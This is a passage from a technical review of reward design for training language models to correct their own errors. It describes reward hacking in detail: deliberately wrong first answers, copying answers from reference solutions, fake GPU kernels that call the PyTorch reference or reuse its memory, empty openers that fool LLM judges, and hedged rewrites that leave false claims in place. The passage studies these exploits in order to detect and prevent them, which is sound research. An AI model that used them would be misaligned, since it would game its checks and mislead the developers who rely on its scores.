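With two attempts, the method compares second attempts only when the first attempts had the same result. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, second attempts were more accurate than first attempts at every number of samples. But the reward had no large bonus for improvement, so this did not test whether the method prevents deliberately wrong first attempts.

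*ProCrit* (2026), a method for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, separates credit in a similar way. It compares drafts with other drafts and rewards revisions separately, so a bad draft gets no credit for a good revision. The revision reward includes a bonus for correcting a wrong draft, but no bonus for a rewrite that leaves correctness unchanged. Training on revisions can still change the drafts, because the same network writes both.

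To separate credit, a program must identify where the first attempt ends. This is easy when the model is prompted to give two labelled answers, but much harder when it corrects a mistake partway through long reasoning. Pavlenko and colleagues also warn that their comparisons become noisy when a group contains few right or few wrong first attempts.

### Self-Disagreement

Abbasloo and Cheng give the only direct report of the exploit. They warn that rewarding a model for correcting flawed first answers encourages it to make those answers worse, and they write that this "has been observed in this codebase". They don't say which model or reward produced it, or how far accuracy fell. Their report is first-hand, and they had little to gain from including it, but it isn't enough to tell how common or severe the problem is.

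Their own method, Self-Disagreement, has the conditions for the exploit because its first and final answers share credit. It works as follows:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same policy argues against that answer, even if the answer seems right. It does not see the reference answer.
3. The policy reads the argument, rules on whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives its final answer.
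4. The verifier checks both of the policy's answers and its ruling. GRPO credits the combined reward to the first answer and to the text containing the ruling and final answer.

The opposing argument receives no update, so the model earns nothing for arguing weakly against itself. The reward has these parts:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first and opposing answers were both wrong
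- 0.4 for a correct ruling
- −0.5 for abandoning a right first answer, or for ending wrong after the opposing answer was right

If the program cannot read the first answer or the ruling, the total reward is −0.75. The table gives the total when both are readable and the ruling is correct.

| First answer | Opposing answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 | 0.9 |
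| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 0.4 |

A model that fails first can therefore get at most the same reward as one that is right throughout. To do so, it must give a wrong answer, fail to find the right one while arguing against that answer, and then find it in the final step. In Abbasloo and Cheng's tests, when Qwen3-8B's own answer and the opposing one were both wrong, it ended on the right answer only 3.5% of the time before training and 4.3% after.

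Those were real errors, and a planted one might be easier to repair. But an easily repaired error is also easy to spot when arguing against the answer. If the opposing argument reaches the right answer, the final answer can bring the total to at most 1.4.

The choice of training questions probably also reduces the incentive to get the first answer wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the 476 of 2,629 questions that the base model solved more than 5% and at most 60% of the time. The model already makes many mistakes on these questions, so it can practise correction often without making more.

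#### A version that would pay for failure

One of their experiments used a reward that does favour failing first. It gives only 0.5 for a right first answer and adds 0.3 when the model makes a correction itself. With a correct ruling, a model that is right throughout gets 0.5 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.9, while one that goes from two wrong answers to a right final one gets 2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7.

First answers did not get noticeably worse. After 150 steps, they were right on 70.64% of 327 questions, compared with 70.95% under the standard reward, a difference of one question. With only one training run for each reward, this suggests that an incentive may have little effect when the model rarely reaches the outcome it rewards. Here the model would have to recover from two wrong answers about 65% of the time before deliberate failure would increase its reward.

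### Checking for deliberate failure

Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks on their trained models. In the first, they compared the accuracy of first answers at matched points in training and found no drop under Self-Disagreement. They call this a control rather than a result, because first answers improved under every kind of training.

A model whose first answers improve with training may still be making some errors deliberately, since those answers might have improved even more otherwise. A comparison with training on single answers is more useful, because a model trained that way can't earn a later reward by failing first. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen's first-answer accuracy was 55.6% after Self-Disagreement and 54.1% after single-answer training. Gemma's was 36.9% and 37.0%, respectively. These results make large-scale deliberate failure unlikely, but a small amount could go unnoticed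 because results varied by around half a point between training runs.

The second check measures how often the final answer repeats the opposing one. A model could give a wrong first answer on purpose, put the right one in its own counter-argument, and then copy it. The rate was 0.693 when training included the exchange but rewarded only the first answer, and it fell to between 0.393 and 0.419 when training also rewarded correct rulings. Without the ruling, it was 0.705. So the models that kept more of their right answers were copying less.

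The third check is for answers that the verifier can't read. An unreadable first answer would be the easiest error to repair, since the model would only have to fix its format. Fewer than 2% of first and final answers were unreadable in every run except SCoRe's on Gemma, where 4.8–5.4% of first answers were. In Self-Disagreement, the −0.75 reward removes any gain from making the first answer unreadable.

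Abbasloo and Cheng note that a model that rejects valid corrections would pass all three checks, so their reward penalizes this behavior separately, and they also measure it separately. Self-Disagreement did make the models less likely to accept valid corrections. When the opposing answer was right and the model's own was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time before training and 53.3% after. Gemma fell from 93.2% to 55.4%. Overall accuracy under challenge still rose for both models, because they gained more from keeping right answers than they lost from rejecting valid corrections.

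### Mistake seeding in chat models

According to the *mistake-seeding* hypothesis, the same problem could arise in ordinary conversations. Developers often train chat models on ratings from people or other models. If raters prefer replies that openly correct an earlier mistake to replies that had nothing to correct, a model might learn to make small mistakes so that it can fix them in later turns.

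The main objection to the idea that models learn to answer wrongly at first is that this kind of training usually rewards only the last response in a conversation. A model may learn to correct mistakes in earlier turns, but the reward is not applied to the responses that contained them. SCoRe gets the same protection from a discount factor of zero.

Selection over several rounds of training could weaken that protection. Suppose developers use a model's responses as the opening turns of conversations in the next round. If the model tends to make small mistakes and then correct them, those opening turns would contain more mistakes. The model would then have more chances to earn reward for correcting, even though no update rewarded a mistake directly.

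Training a model on conversations that contain mistakes rewards it for correcting them, whoever made them. This makes the model's own slips more common only if whatever makes it correct more also makes it slip more. Slips also lose reward whenever a rater scores the response that contains them. Planting slips to correct later would have to gain more reward from the corrections than it loses on the responses with the slips, which seems unlikely unless raters overlook small errors or value corrections very highly.

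Developers commonly choose between saved versions of a model, which is a simpler form of selection. Kumar and colleagues kept the version with the highest training reward from each run. If that reward includes the bonus, this choice can favour worse first attempts even though the update does not. With α = 10, if two versions have equally accurate second attempts but their first attempts are right 60% and 58% of the time, the version at 58% scores 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 higher. Developers can avoid this by choosing on accuracy alone.

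Nobody has publicly demonstrated mistake seeding in a deployed model. The exploit that Abbasloo and Cheng report makes the idea more plausible, but it arose in experiments on correction training, and they don't describe anything similar in ordinary chat training. A chatbot making a mistake and then fixing it is weak evidence of seeding, because models do this without any incentive to plant errors.

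## When the right answer is copied from the reference

A model that can read the reference solution can copy its final answer instead of repairing the mistake, and answer matching won't detect this. The copying is obvious in the pasted attempt at the remainder problem, because the right answer comes after a false statement. Real cases are harder to spot, because every statement may be true and the final answer right even though a step in the middle is never justified.

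### How often a model borrows

Shen and colleagues measured this in the paper that introduced RC-OPD. They sampled four answers from an unmodified Qwen3-4B for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the 30 in AIME 2025, then repeated the test with a worked solution and its final answer in the prompt. The model wrote every answer from scratch rather than repairing a failed attempt.

They counted an answer as borrowed only if the response relied on the reference for the final answer or a necessary intermediate conclusion and never justified it. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each complete response twice, and cases where its two verdicts differed were reviewed.

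| Condition | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 71.7% (86 of 120) | 67.5% (81 of 120) |
| With the reference | 99.2% (119) | 98.3% (118) |
| With the reference, borrowed answers counted as wrong | 75.8% (91) | 73.3% (88) |

With the reference, the model got 237 of 240 answers right, and the judge found borrowing in 58 of them, or about a quarter. In one, the model writes "But why 56?" about a count in the reference, then skips the counting argument "since the reference solution says this is the case". In another, it takes the probability that two line segments intersect, 17/36, from the reference and credits a detailed analysis that it never gives. In a third, it calls the reference's argument "very confusing" but accepts its count of 451, which doubles to the final answer, 902. Without the reference, the model had failed all three problems.

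The reference added 70 right answers, but only 12 of that gain remain when copied answers are excluded. Some of the other 58 may be answers to problems the model could have solved itself, where it copied the answer from the prompt instead of working it out.

The comparison with the baseline is also uneven, because Shen and colleagues did not filter the answers written without a reference, and models state unsupported conclusions in those too. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers. They call a sudden jump to a correct result with no valid derivation a *miracle step*. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with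 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They consider memorised answers a likely cause, though the link is only a correlation. Robert and Qader cite evidence that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. Filtering out unsupported conclusions would therefore probably have lowered the baseline as well.

The judge could also be wrong. If it missed twelve cases of borrowing, no gain is left, and if it wrongly flagged twelve, the true gain is twice as large. Shen and colleagues do not report how often the judge's two verdicts agreed or how they compared with human grades.

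The experiment shows what a model writes when it can see the solution, but the teacher in self-distillation writes nothing. The student writes without seeing a reference, so any habit it has picked up would appear as unsupported conclusions. Shen and colleagues did not count unsupported conclusions in the answers of models trained with RC-OPD, so the experiment doesn't show whether their method reduces them.

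### A twenty-point gain from leaked answers

Copying can also inflate an estimate of how much a method could achieve. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a model could gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, if another model rewrote the prompts. They took several rewrites of each problem and kept whichever worked best. A rewritten question can give away the solution in the same way as a rewrite of a failed answer.

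The first estimate was a gain of 20 points, all of it from rewrites that contained the rewriter's unfinished reasoning, including the answer. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues excluded every rewrite that contained a solution or an answer, the possible gain fell to about 2 points. It rose to between 8.5 and 10.5 points when they allowed a short hint about strategy.

Picking the best of several rewrites greatly amplifies the effect of rare leaks. If 5% of rewrites contain the answer and each problem has eight rewrites, 34% of problems have at least one leak, and choosing by accuracy will tend to select it.

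Training a rewriter didn't solve this. The rewriters either failed to learn or began leaking answers again. When the rules prevented leaks, one rewriter changed accuracy by about a point, which was indistinguishable from noise.

Another reward measures how well a rewrite brings the student into agreement with a teacher model, regardless of the final answer. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.41, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Rewrites that led to correct answers therefore tended to rank lower, and training on this reward would favour those that led to wrong answers.

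Models don't always copy the answer when the prompt contains a solution. On 57 problems that the student model had always failed, it succeeded only 17.5% of the time when given the full worked solution. The borrowing experiment, where scores were near-perfect, used a different model, Qwen3-4B, and a prompt that also supplied the final answer.

### Kernels that call the reference

In some tasks, developers can't hide the reference because it defines the problem. In the benchmark KernelBench, a model is given a program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write custom GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) that compute the same thing faster. The model can always get the right output by calling the PyTorch operations it was meant to replace.

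In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models on this task with reinforcement learning. A kernel with the wrong output earned 0, and a correct one earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. Copying the PyTorch code therefore earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, while a genuine kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed earned 0.8.

GRPO strengthens the incentive to copy when the model can't yet write working kernels. If one of 16 attempts copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, however small the copy's reward.

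In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often exploited this. Baronio and colleagues describe three forms and a rule against each:

- The model copied the PyTorch code. They gave zero reward to code containing PyTorch's neural-network modules or functions.
- It wrote a broken kernel with instructions to fall back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. They gave zero reward to code containing "try" or "except", the Python keywords for this.
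- It made its answer an empty subclass of the reference program, which inherits all the reference's behaviour. They gave zero reward to code containing "pass", the keyword that marks an empty body.

They also switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which was more likely to find a genuine solution, but it still copied part of the reference. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the ones that needed little compute and left the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch. They responded with a stricter check that gave zero reward to any solution that used PyTorch's functional operators.

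These rules remove the reward for the forms of copying they cover, but the paper gives no counts of copying from before and after the rules were added, so it doesn't show how much remained. Banning particular words can also reject legitimate code. One kernel that the paper presents as a success uses PyTorch's neural-network module to store its parameters, so the actual rule must have been narrower than the one described.

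One exploit was not visible in the code. KernelBench's grader ran the reference first, and the new kernel's output could then be assigned the same block of memory, which still held the reference's results. When that happened, a kernel that computed only part of the output would pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes another fix, which keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is over so that the new kernel can't reuse that space.

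#### Checking that a kernel does some work

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found six ways to fake a kernel. Their first check follows the names used in the code and requires at least one custom kernel to be reachable from the main program. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a check that runs the code and rejects it if no custom kernel executes. The table applies both checks to the six fakes.

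| Fake | A kernel must be reachable | A kernel must run |
|---|---|---|
| Calls PyTorch and has no kernel | Caught | Caught |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | Caught | Caught |
| Puts the kernel behind a condition that is never met | Passes | Caught |
| Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Passes | Passes |
| Computes the result in PyTorch, then copies it with a kernel | Passes | Passes |
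| Uses kernels only to add zeros or multiply by ones | Passes | Passes |

The partly merged kernels from the Kevin experiments would also pass both checks, since they contain a real kernel that does some of the computation. To catch what the first check misses, Tehrani and colleagues had GPT-5 read each remaining program, giving it a list of known fakes and a category for new ones. The model in training was also a version of GPT-5, so the two may have shared blind spots.

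### What each defence lets through

In mathematics, developers can edit the reference before the model reads it, most simply by deleting the final answer. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this for two benchmarks. A model rewrote each solution to stop before the last step, and a text search checked for remaining answers. Only four solutions in one benchmark and two in the other still stated the answer. The other matches were incidental, but in some the same number appeared as the value just before the final step.

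This would not have prevented the copying in Shen and colleagues' examples. The 56 and the 17/36 are intermediate results, and the third solution would still contain 451 if it stopped just before 902. A text search also misses answers written in another form, such as the k + 1 in one of InT's replacement steps.

#### Showing less of the solution

A hint gives the model less to copy than a reference solution does, as long as it doesn't reveal that solution. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), 14.2% of model-written interventions revealed the full solution, compared with 5.4% of human ones. Even hints meant to be abstract need checking. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* removed 55 of its 4,953 hints because they revealed the answer.

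Abstract hints seem to teach models more than answers do. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares hints that reveal different amounts of the solution. High-level cues gave the best accuracy, and stating the answer severely harmed performance on new problems. Robert and Qader report a similar result when a strong model taught a weaker one. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, the student scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, and 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step without the calculations.

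Hints still let the model borrow a strategy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, strategy hints accounted for most of the gain that remained after the leaks were gone. A model that would not have thought of the strategy itself may be just as stuck on the next problem.

Instead of shortening the reference, developers can reduce its influence on the teacher's predictions. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) combines a teacher that sees the first part of a solution with one that sees all of it:

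log q = log q_part + λ(log q_full − log q_part) − C

Here q_part and q_full are the two teachers' probabilities for a token, and C makes the combined probabilities add up to one. Suppose q_part is 0.30 and q_full is 0.90 for the token "3". At λ = 0.6, the setting that Robert and Qader report, the student's target is 0.73 if we treat all other tokens as a single token. This weakens the pull towards the reference's conclusion, but most of it remains. They report that shortcuts fell by just over 20%.

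A solution to a different problem gives the model nothing useful to copy, so it is a good control for copying. In one comparison in *Rethinking Privileged Information*, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.6% on four mathematics tests before training, 59.5% after self-distillation with the correct solutions and 67.6% with mismatched ones. Copying can't explain the gain from mismatched solutions. They may not beat correct solutions in other settings, because the benefit of the correct solution varied with the teacher's mode, the model's size and the training data.

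#### One step and a continuation

InT limits the repair to one step, which restricts how much the model can copy from the reference, but one step can still contain the 56. That step would pass the continuation test, because the model only has to use the 56 rather than find it.

The continuation test can also increase the share of leaks, much as choosing the best prompt rewrite did. Suppose 2% of repairs reveal the answer and always pass, while the others pass 24% of the time, close to InT's rate. Leaks would make up almost 8% of the accepted repairs. Developers should therefore check for leaks again after the test, when they are more common.

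#### Judging the derivation

The only way to tell whether the model derived the 56 is to check the reasoning itself. Searching for telltale phrases is easier but less reliable. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) describes a search for phrases such as "the rubric says" in research proposals that a model wrote with a marking guide in view. The researchers also read all 50 samples for each method. For two of the methods, the search flagged 4% of outputs, all false alarms caused by ordinary uses of the word "criterion". Phrase matching would catch the model that openly accepts the 56, but not one that states the number without mentioning the reference.

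Mang and colleagues trained a small model to grade whole solutions from 0 to 10 against criteria for each problem, including explicit links between steps. They then used the grade as the reward instead of answer matching. Miracle steps, or jumps to an answer, fell from 175 to 50 according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the criteria. People who checked Gemini's judgments found them reliable and not biased towards the new model. The training prompts contained no reference solutions, and nobody has shown the same reduction for conclusions copied from a reference.

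The grader still missed many flawed solutions. Its F1 score, which combines missed flaws with false alarms, was 0.693 out of a maximum of 1. Even among solutions with the top grade of 10, 17.6% reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118 after training. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

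A single grade for a whole solution rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In those with the right final answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong and would have earned the same positive reward as the correct steps. The paper's method rewards each step separately, so a conclusion copied from the reference could lose credit without lowering the reward for the correct steps around it, if the judge detects that its derivation is missing.

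## When a judge or a similarity score grades the correction

A false claim in a biography, a weak paragraph in an essay or a grammar mistake usually has many acceptable corrections, so a program can't check a correction by matching it to a single answer. Developers instead score how similar the correction is to a reference, or have a judge, usually another language model, grade it. Both methods can reward text that still contains the error.

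### How similarity can reward leaving an error alone

*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) gives an example from a language learner's essay: "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator replaced "to" with "true for", and another replaced it with "relevant to".

Suppose the first annotator's nine-word version is the reference, and the reward falls by one ninth for each word edit needed to match it. The uncorrected sentence needs two edits, changing "to" to "true" and adding "for", so it scores 7/9, or 0.78. The second annotator's version is also two edits away, so a model would earn the same 0.78 for this valid correction as for leaving the error in place.

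More references help, but slowly. Choshen and Abend had crowdworkers correct 52 short sentences and estimated that each had 1,351 valid corrections on average. Most of these are rare, but other annotators judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time. With 20 references per sentence, a perfect system that corrected as people do would exactly match a reference only about half the time.

#### When not correcting pays

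Choshen and Abend worked out when a system does better by leaving a suspicious phrase alone. Their condition uses three probabilities:

- p_detect is the probability that a phrase the system considers wrong really is wrong.
- p_correct is the probability that the system finds a valid correction for it.
- p_coverage is the probability that the references include a given valid correction.

If matching a reference earns 1, editing the phrase earns p_correct × p_coverage on average. Leaving it alone earns 1 − p_detect, the chance that it was right all along. Not correcting therefore pays when

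p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

If p_detect = 0.8, p_correct = 0.6 and p_coverage = 0.3, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for editing the phrase and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for leaving it alone. The system therefore maximizes its expected score by doing nothing, even though the phrase is probably wrong and the system could probably fix it. Editing would score higher if the references covered more than a third of valid corrections.

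Many scores also penalise a wrong edit more than a missed error. If an edit that matches no reference loses 0.5 points, editing scores 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.5 = −0.23 on average, and coverage would have to exceed 78% for that average to be positive.

The training data matters too. If every phrase the system suspects is actually wrong, leaving one alone earns nothing, so editing can't score lower unless there is a penalty. With the penalty of 0.5, leaving errors alone scores higher on average whenever edits match a reference less than a third of the time.

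The systems that Choshen and Abend examined behaved as the condition predicts. They often made an order of magnitude fewer corrections than human annotators, especially for types of error with many valid corrections. Those systems date from 2014 to 2016 and may also have lacked the ability to find better wording, so the incentive may be only part of the explanation. Their caution did not hurt their scores. The usual measure was F0.5, which combines precision (the share of edits that are right) and recall (the share of errors corrected), with more weight on precision. With two references, a perfect corrector would score only 0.42, and two of the systems scored higher.

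### What a newer reward pays for an edit

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *VAA-CSEC*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to correct errors of meaning in Chinese sentences. Their reward counts the edits needed to reach the reference, the edits the model made, and the edits still remaining. It then calculates

useful edits = (needed + made − remaining) / 2

Dividing the useful edits by the edits made gives precision, and dividing them by the edits needed gives recall. The reward combines the two into an F0.5 score and sets five prices:

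| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Output matches the reference | 3.4 |
| Some useful edits, and no more edits than needed | 2 × F0.5 |
| Some useful edits, but too many in total | 2 × F0.5 − 0.8 × excess |
| No useful edits | 0 |
| Output worse than the original | Down to −1.5 |

The excess is the number of surplus edits divided by the number needed, up to a maximum of 2.

Under this reward, leaving an error alone earns 0, while over-correcting can earn a negative reward. For example, the correction "This holds particularly true for people who live abroad" makes six word edits to the learner's sentence where two were needed. It fixes the error, so recall is 1, but precision is a third and F0.5 is 0.38. The excess is 2, so the reward is 0.77 − 1.6 = −0.83. In general, a correction that removes the whole error earns a negative reward if it makes more than 2.25 times the necessary edits.

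The results suggest that models correct slightly more cautiously after training with this reward. Ordinary GRPO lowered recall by 0.4 to 0.8 points in all four comparisons with the fine-tuned model it started from, and raised precision in three. The differences are small, and the paper's experiments do not isolate the effect of the over-correction penalty. Han and colleagues want minimal edits because language models tend to rewrite whole sentences when asked to correct them.

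That preference becomes a problem when a rewrite is the better correction. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic scores with human rankings of twelve English correction systems. ERRANT, a standard measure that counts edits shared with a reference, had a 0.39 correlation with the human rankings. The correlation fell to −0.58 when two sets of fluent human corrections were added. With so few systems, two additions can move this figure a lot, and the rank correlation fell less, from 0.36 to −0.13.

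Ryu and colleagues trained an evaluator, SURE, on pairs of corrections and on labels showing whether each marked error was gone. Once trained, it needs no reference, and its correlation with human rankings was 0.93 without the fluent corrections and 0.98 with them. One reference-based measure, JELV 2.0, stayed above 0.94, so using a reference does not always cause the problem. Neither result shows how well the scores would match human rankings if a model were trained to maximise them.

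### Correcting false claims in prose

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to correct false claims in its own long answers. Their method relies on *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity:

1. The model answers a question that calls for many facts.
2. One probe finds the checkable claims, and another estimates the probability that each is false. Claims at 0.7 or above go to the next step.
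3. In a separate prompt, the model sees the flagged claim and chooses to keep, correct or retract it. It then writes a short continuation, such as "actually, let me check that", followed by the correction.
4. Another probe scores the result. There is one for corrections and one for retractions.

To train the scoring probes, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled hundreds of thousands of the untrained model's attempts to deal with false claims. It sorted attempted corrections into five groups:

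| Label | Meaning | Share before training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Replaces the false claim and adds no new error | 14.7% |
| New Incorrect | Fixes the claim but adds a new error | 3.1% |
| Failed Fix | Changes something but does not correct the error | 72.9% |
| Retracted | Withdraws the claim without replacing it | 5.2% |
| Incorrect Maintain | Defends the false claim | 4.2% |

"Failed Fix" includes corrections that only soften the wording of a false claim. In an example from the grading instructions, an answer calls an invented physicist, Jordan Thompson, "instrumental" in a field, and the attempted correction says that Thompson "has been part of a team contributing" to it. The new claim is more modest but still false, because Thompson doesn't exist. This is a superficial rewrite in prose, and a judge that looked only for a more careful tone might reward it.

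The reward for a correction is the probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Vague corrections earn 0, and unreadable ones earn −0.2. Retractions can earn at most 0.65 because they are easier than corrections.

#### Results

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, choosing the best of 32 attempts for each flagged claim. Only 13 percentage points of this came directly from corrections and retractions. Another 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model already reduced false claims by about 31% with the same detector and its own corrections inserted.

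The detector caught 56% of the remaining false claims. The model fixed 22% of those caught, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. It therefore fixed about one in eight of the remaining false claims.

Training also made the model worse at handling false alarms. About one in seven flagged claims was actually true. Before training, the model kept roughly 30–40% of these claims, but afterwards it changed or retracted close to 100% of them, because the published reward rules give credit for corrections and retractions but not for keeping a claim, and the scoring probes were trained only on false claims. The 58% figure already subtracts the true claims that the model spoiled.

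Early in training, the model also favoured the easier option, retracting a false claim instead of fixing it. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the detector caught, up from 13%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to under 3%. The reward includes a growing deduction for retractions when they exceed 40% of responses. By step 96, the model correctly retracted about 21% of the detected false claims and fixed 10%.

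Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model learned to fool the probes. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its internal activity. It could still raise its score by choosing words that the probes overrate. Their evaluation might miss some cases of this because it uses the same Gemini instructions that produced the probes' training labels, although they also checked more than 500 examples by hand.

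Some corrections labelled "Fixed" are less specific than the claims they replace. In one, the model replaces an invented 2010 study with a reference to "numerous studies". A vaguer claim may be the best available correction when the study doesn't exist, but a model could overuse vagueness to avoid committing to facts.

### When the judge is easier to satisfy than the reader

In an earlier version of the same project, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy directly on a language model's grades, and the policy made more false claims. They think this happened because the judge was poor at telling good corrections from bad ones, but they did not repeat the experiment with their final method.

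A later comparison supports that explanation. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and either the probes or the model itself, acting as judge, chose the best. A single random response fixed the claim about 4% of the time, the judge's choice 6%, and the probes' choice 14%. The model's internal activity contained information about the quality of corrections that was missing from its written grades.

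A judge can also mislead a model that isn't being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of GPT-3.5 graded each draft and suggested improvements, while people graded the drafts separately with the same marking guide. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, but the human scores fell in the last round. Human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, the most clear-cut part of the guide.

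The gap seems to have come from the author and judge sharing a conversation. The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it graded each essay without the earlier drafts. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge had different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. These models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones, but grading each correction in a fresh context takes little effort.

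#### Judges that can see the reference

A judge can be fooled even when it is given a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges often accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". The false positive rate reached 80% in some cases, and both general models and dedicated answer checkers were vulnerable. A program that matches final answers would reject these responses because they contain nothing to match.

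According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, one policy discovered these openers by itself during training and ended up writing almost nothing else. The same work produced judges trained to resist them, which accepted far fewer empty responses. That result doesn't show that a judge can recognise a fluent correction that leaves the original error in place.

### Paying for style only when the correction is right

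Developers often also reward clarity, effort or good use of sources. If they simply add these rewards to the reward for correctness, a model can earn them with wrong answers.

Suppose a right correction earns 1 and polished wording earns another 0.3. One policy writes plainly and is right 30% of the time, while another writes polished prose and is right 20% of the time.

| Reward | Plain, 30% right | Polished, 20% right |
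|---|---|---|
| Style added to correctness | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Style paid only if right | 0.30 | 0.20 × 1.3 = 0.26 |

Adding the style reward to the correctness reward favours the more polished but less accurate policy. Rewarding style only when the correction is right, known as *gating*, favours the more accurate one. Gating limits the trade-off but doesn't remove it, since the polished policy would still get the higher reward if it were right more than 23% of the time. The style bonus should therefore be small.

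Giving the style bonus only to correct answers matters most when every attempt in a group fails. Without this gating, if only some of the wrong corrections are polished, GRPO turns a tiny style bonus into a large advantage, as it does with the small reward for changing an answer. With gating, every attempt earns 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this failure in a model trained to answer questions by searching. The reward added terms for using sources and searching efficiently to a score for the answer. It climbed to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a gate based on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer:

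reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extra terms

where σ is the logistic function. The extra terms count for nothing when F1 is 0, 31% when it is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1. A version without the gate performed worse.

This evidence comes from one practitioner's runs on one kind of task. Verma also reports that two evaluations of the best model averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the drop that gating was meant to fix. The arithmetic supports gating more strongly than these results do.

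Word overlap would be a poor gate for corrections. The learner's uncorrected sentence has an F1 of 0.82 with the first annotator's version, so the gate would let through 57% of the style reward. A gate for corrections should depend on whether the error is gone, and if a judge decides that, the gate is only as reliable as the judge.

### Testing a reward on bad corrections

Developers can find many of these faults before training by writing bad corrections and scoring them. The table shows how the reward from Han and colleagues scores such corrections of the learner's sentence, with edits counted in words and "true for" as the reference.

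| Correction | Is the error gone? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No | 0 |
| "especially with people" | No | 0.83 |
| "especially for people" | No, a word is still missing | 1.67 |
| "especially relevant to people" | Yes | 0.83 |
| "This matters most to people who live abroad" | Yes | 0 |
| "especially true for people" | Yes | 3.4 |

Replacing one wrong word with another earns as much reward as the second annotator's valid correction, and an unfinished correction earns twice as much. A model could therefore earn reward by changing a suspicious word without knowing how to fix it.

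The test also shows that the penalty for making a sentence worse never applies. The penalty requires a negative number of useful edits, which means more remaining edits than needed and made edits combined. This is impossible with an ordinary edit distance, because undoing the model's edits and then making the needed ones always reaches the reference. The training code may differ from the published formula, but running it on a few constructed examples would show in minutes whether it does.

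Changing the penalties would not fully fix this reward. "Especially with" and "especially relevant to" are each one edit from the original and two from the reference, so any formula based only on these distances gives them the same score. Distinguishing them requires more references or a judge that checks the error.

The test set for a judge should include enough examples of each failure described above: an empty opening phrase, a softened claim, a new falsehood, and an apology followed by the same error. If a judge accepts 5% of softened claims, a test with 20 of them has a 36% chance of missing this weakness, while one with 100 has less than a 1% chance. Rare mistakes by the judge matter because GRPO strongly reinforces a wrongly accepted correction when the rest of its group fails.

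In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of testing on a larger scale, for a model that converts document pages into structured text. Their reward has 34 terms, 12 of them penalties for particular errors such as merged or split tables. To make the reward well defined and hard to game, they tested every term against known correct transcriptions before training. A perfect transcription should trigger no penalties, so this test catches terms that punish good work, but finding terms that reward bad work also requires deliberately damaged examples.

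## How to test whether a model really corrects its errors

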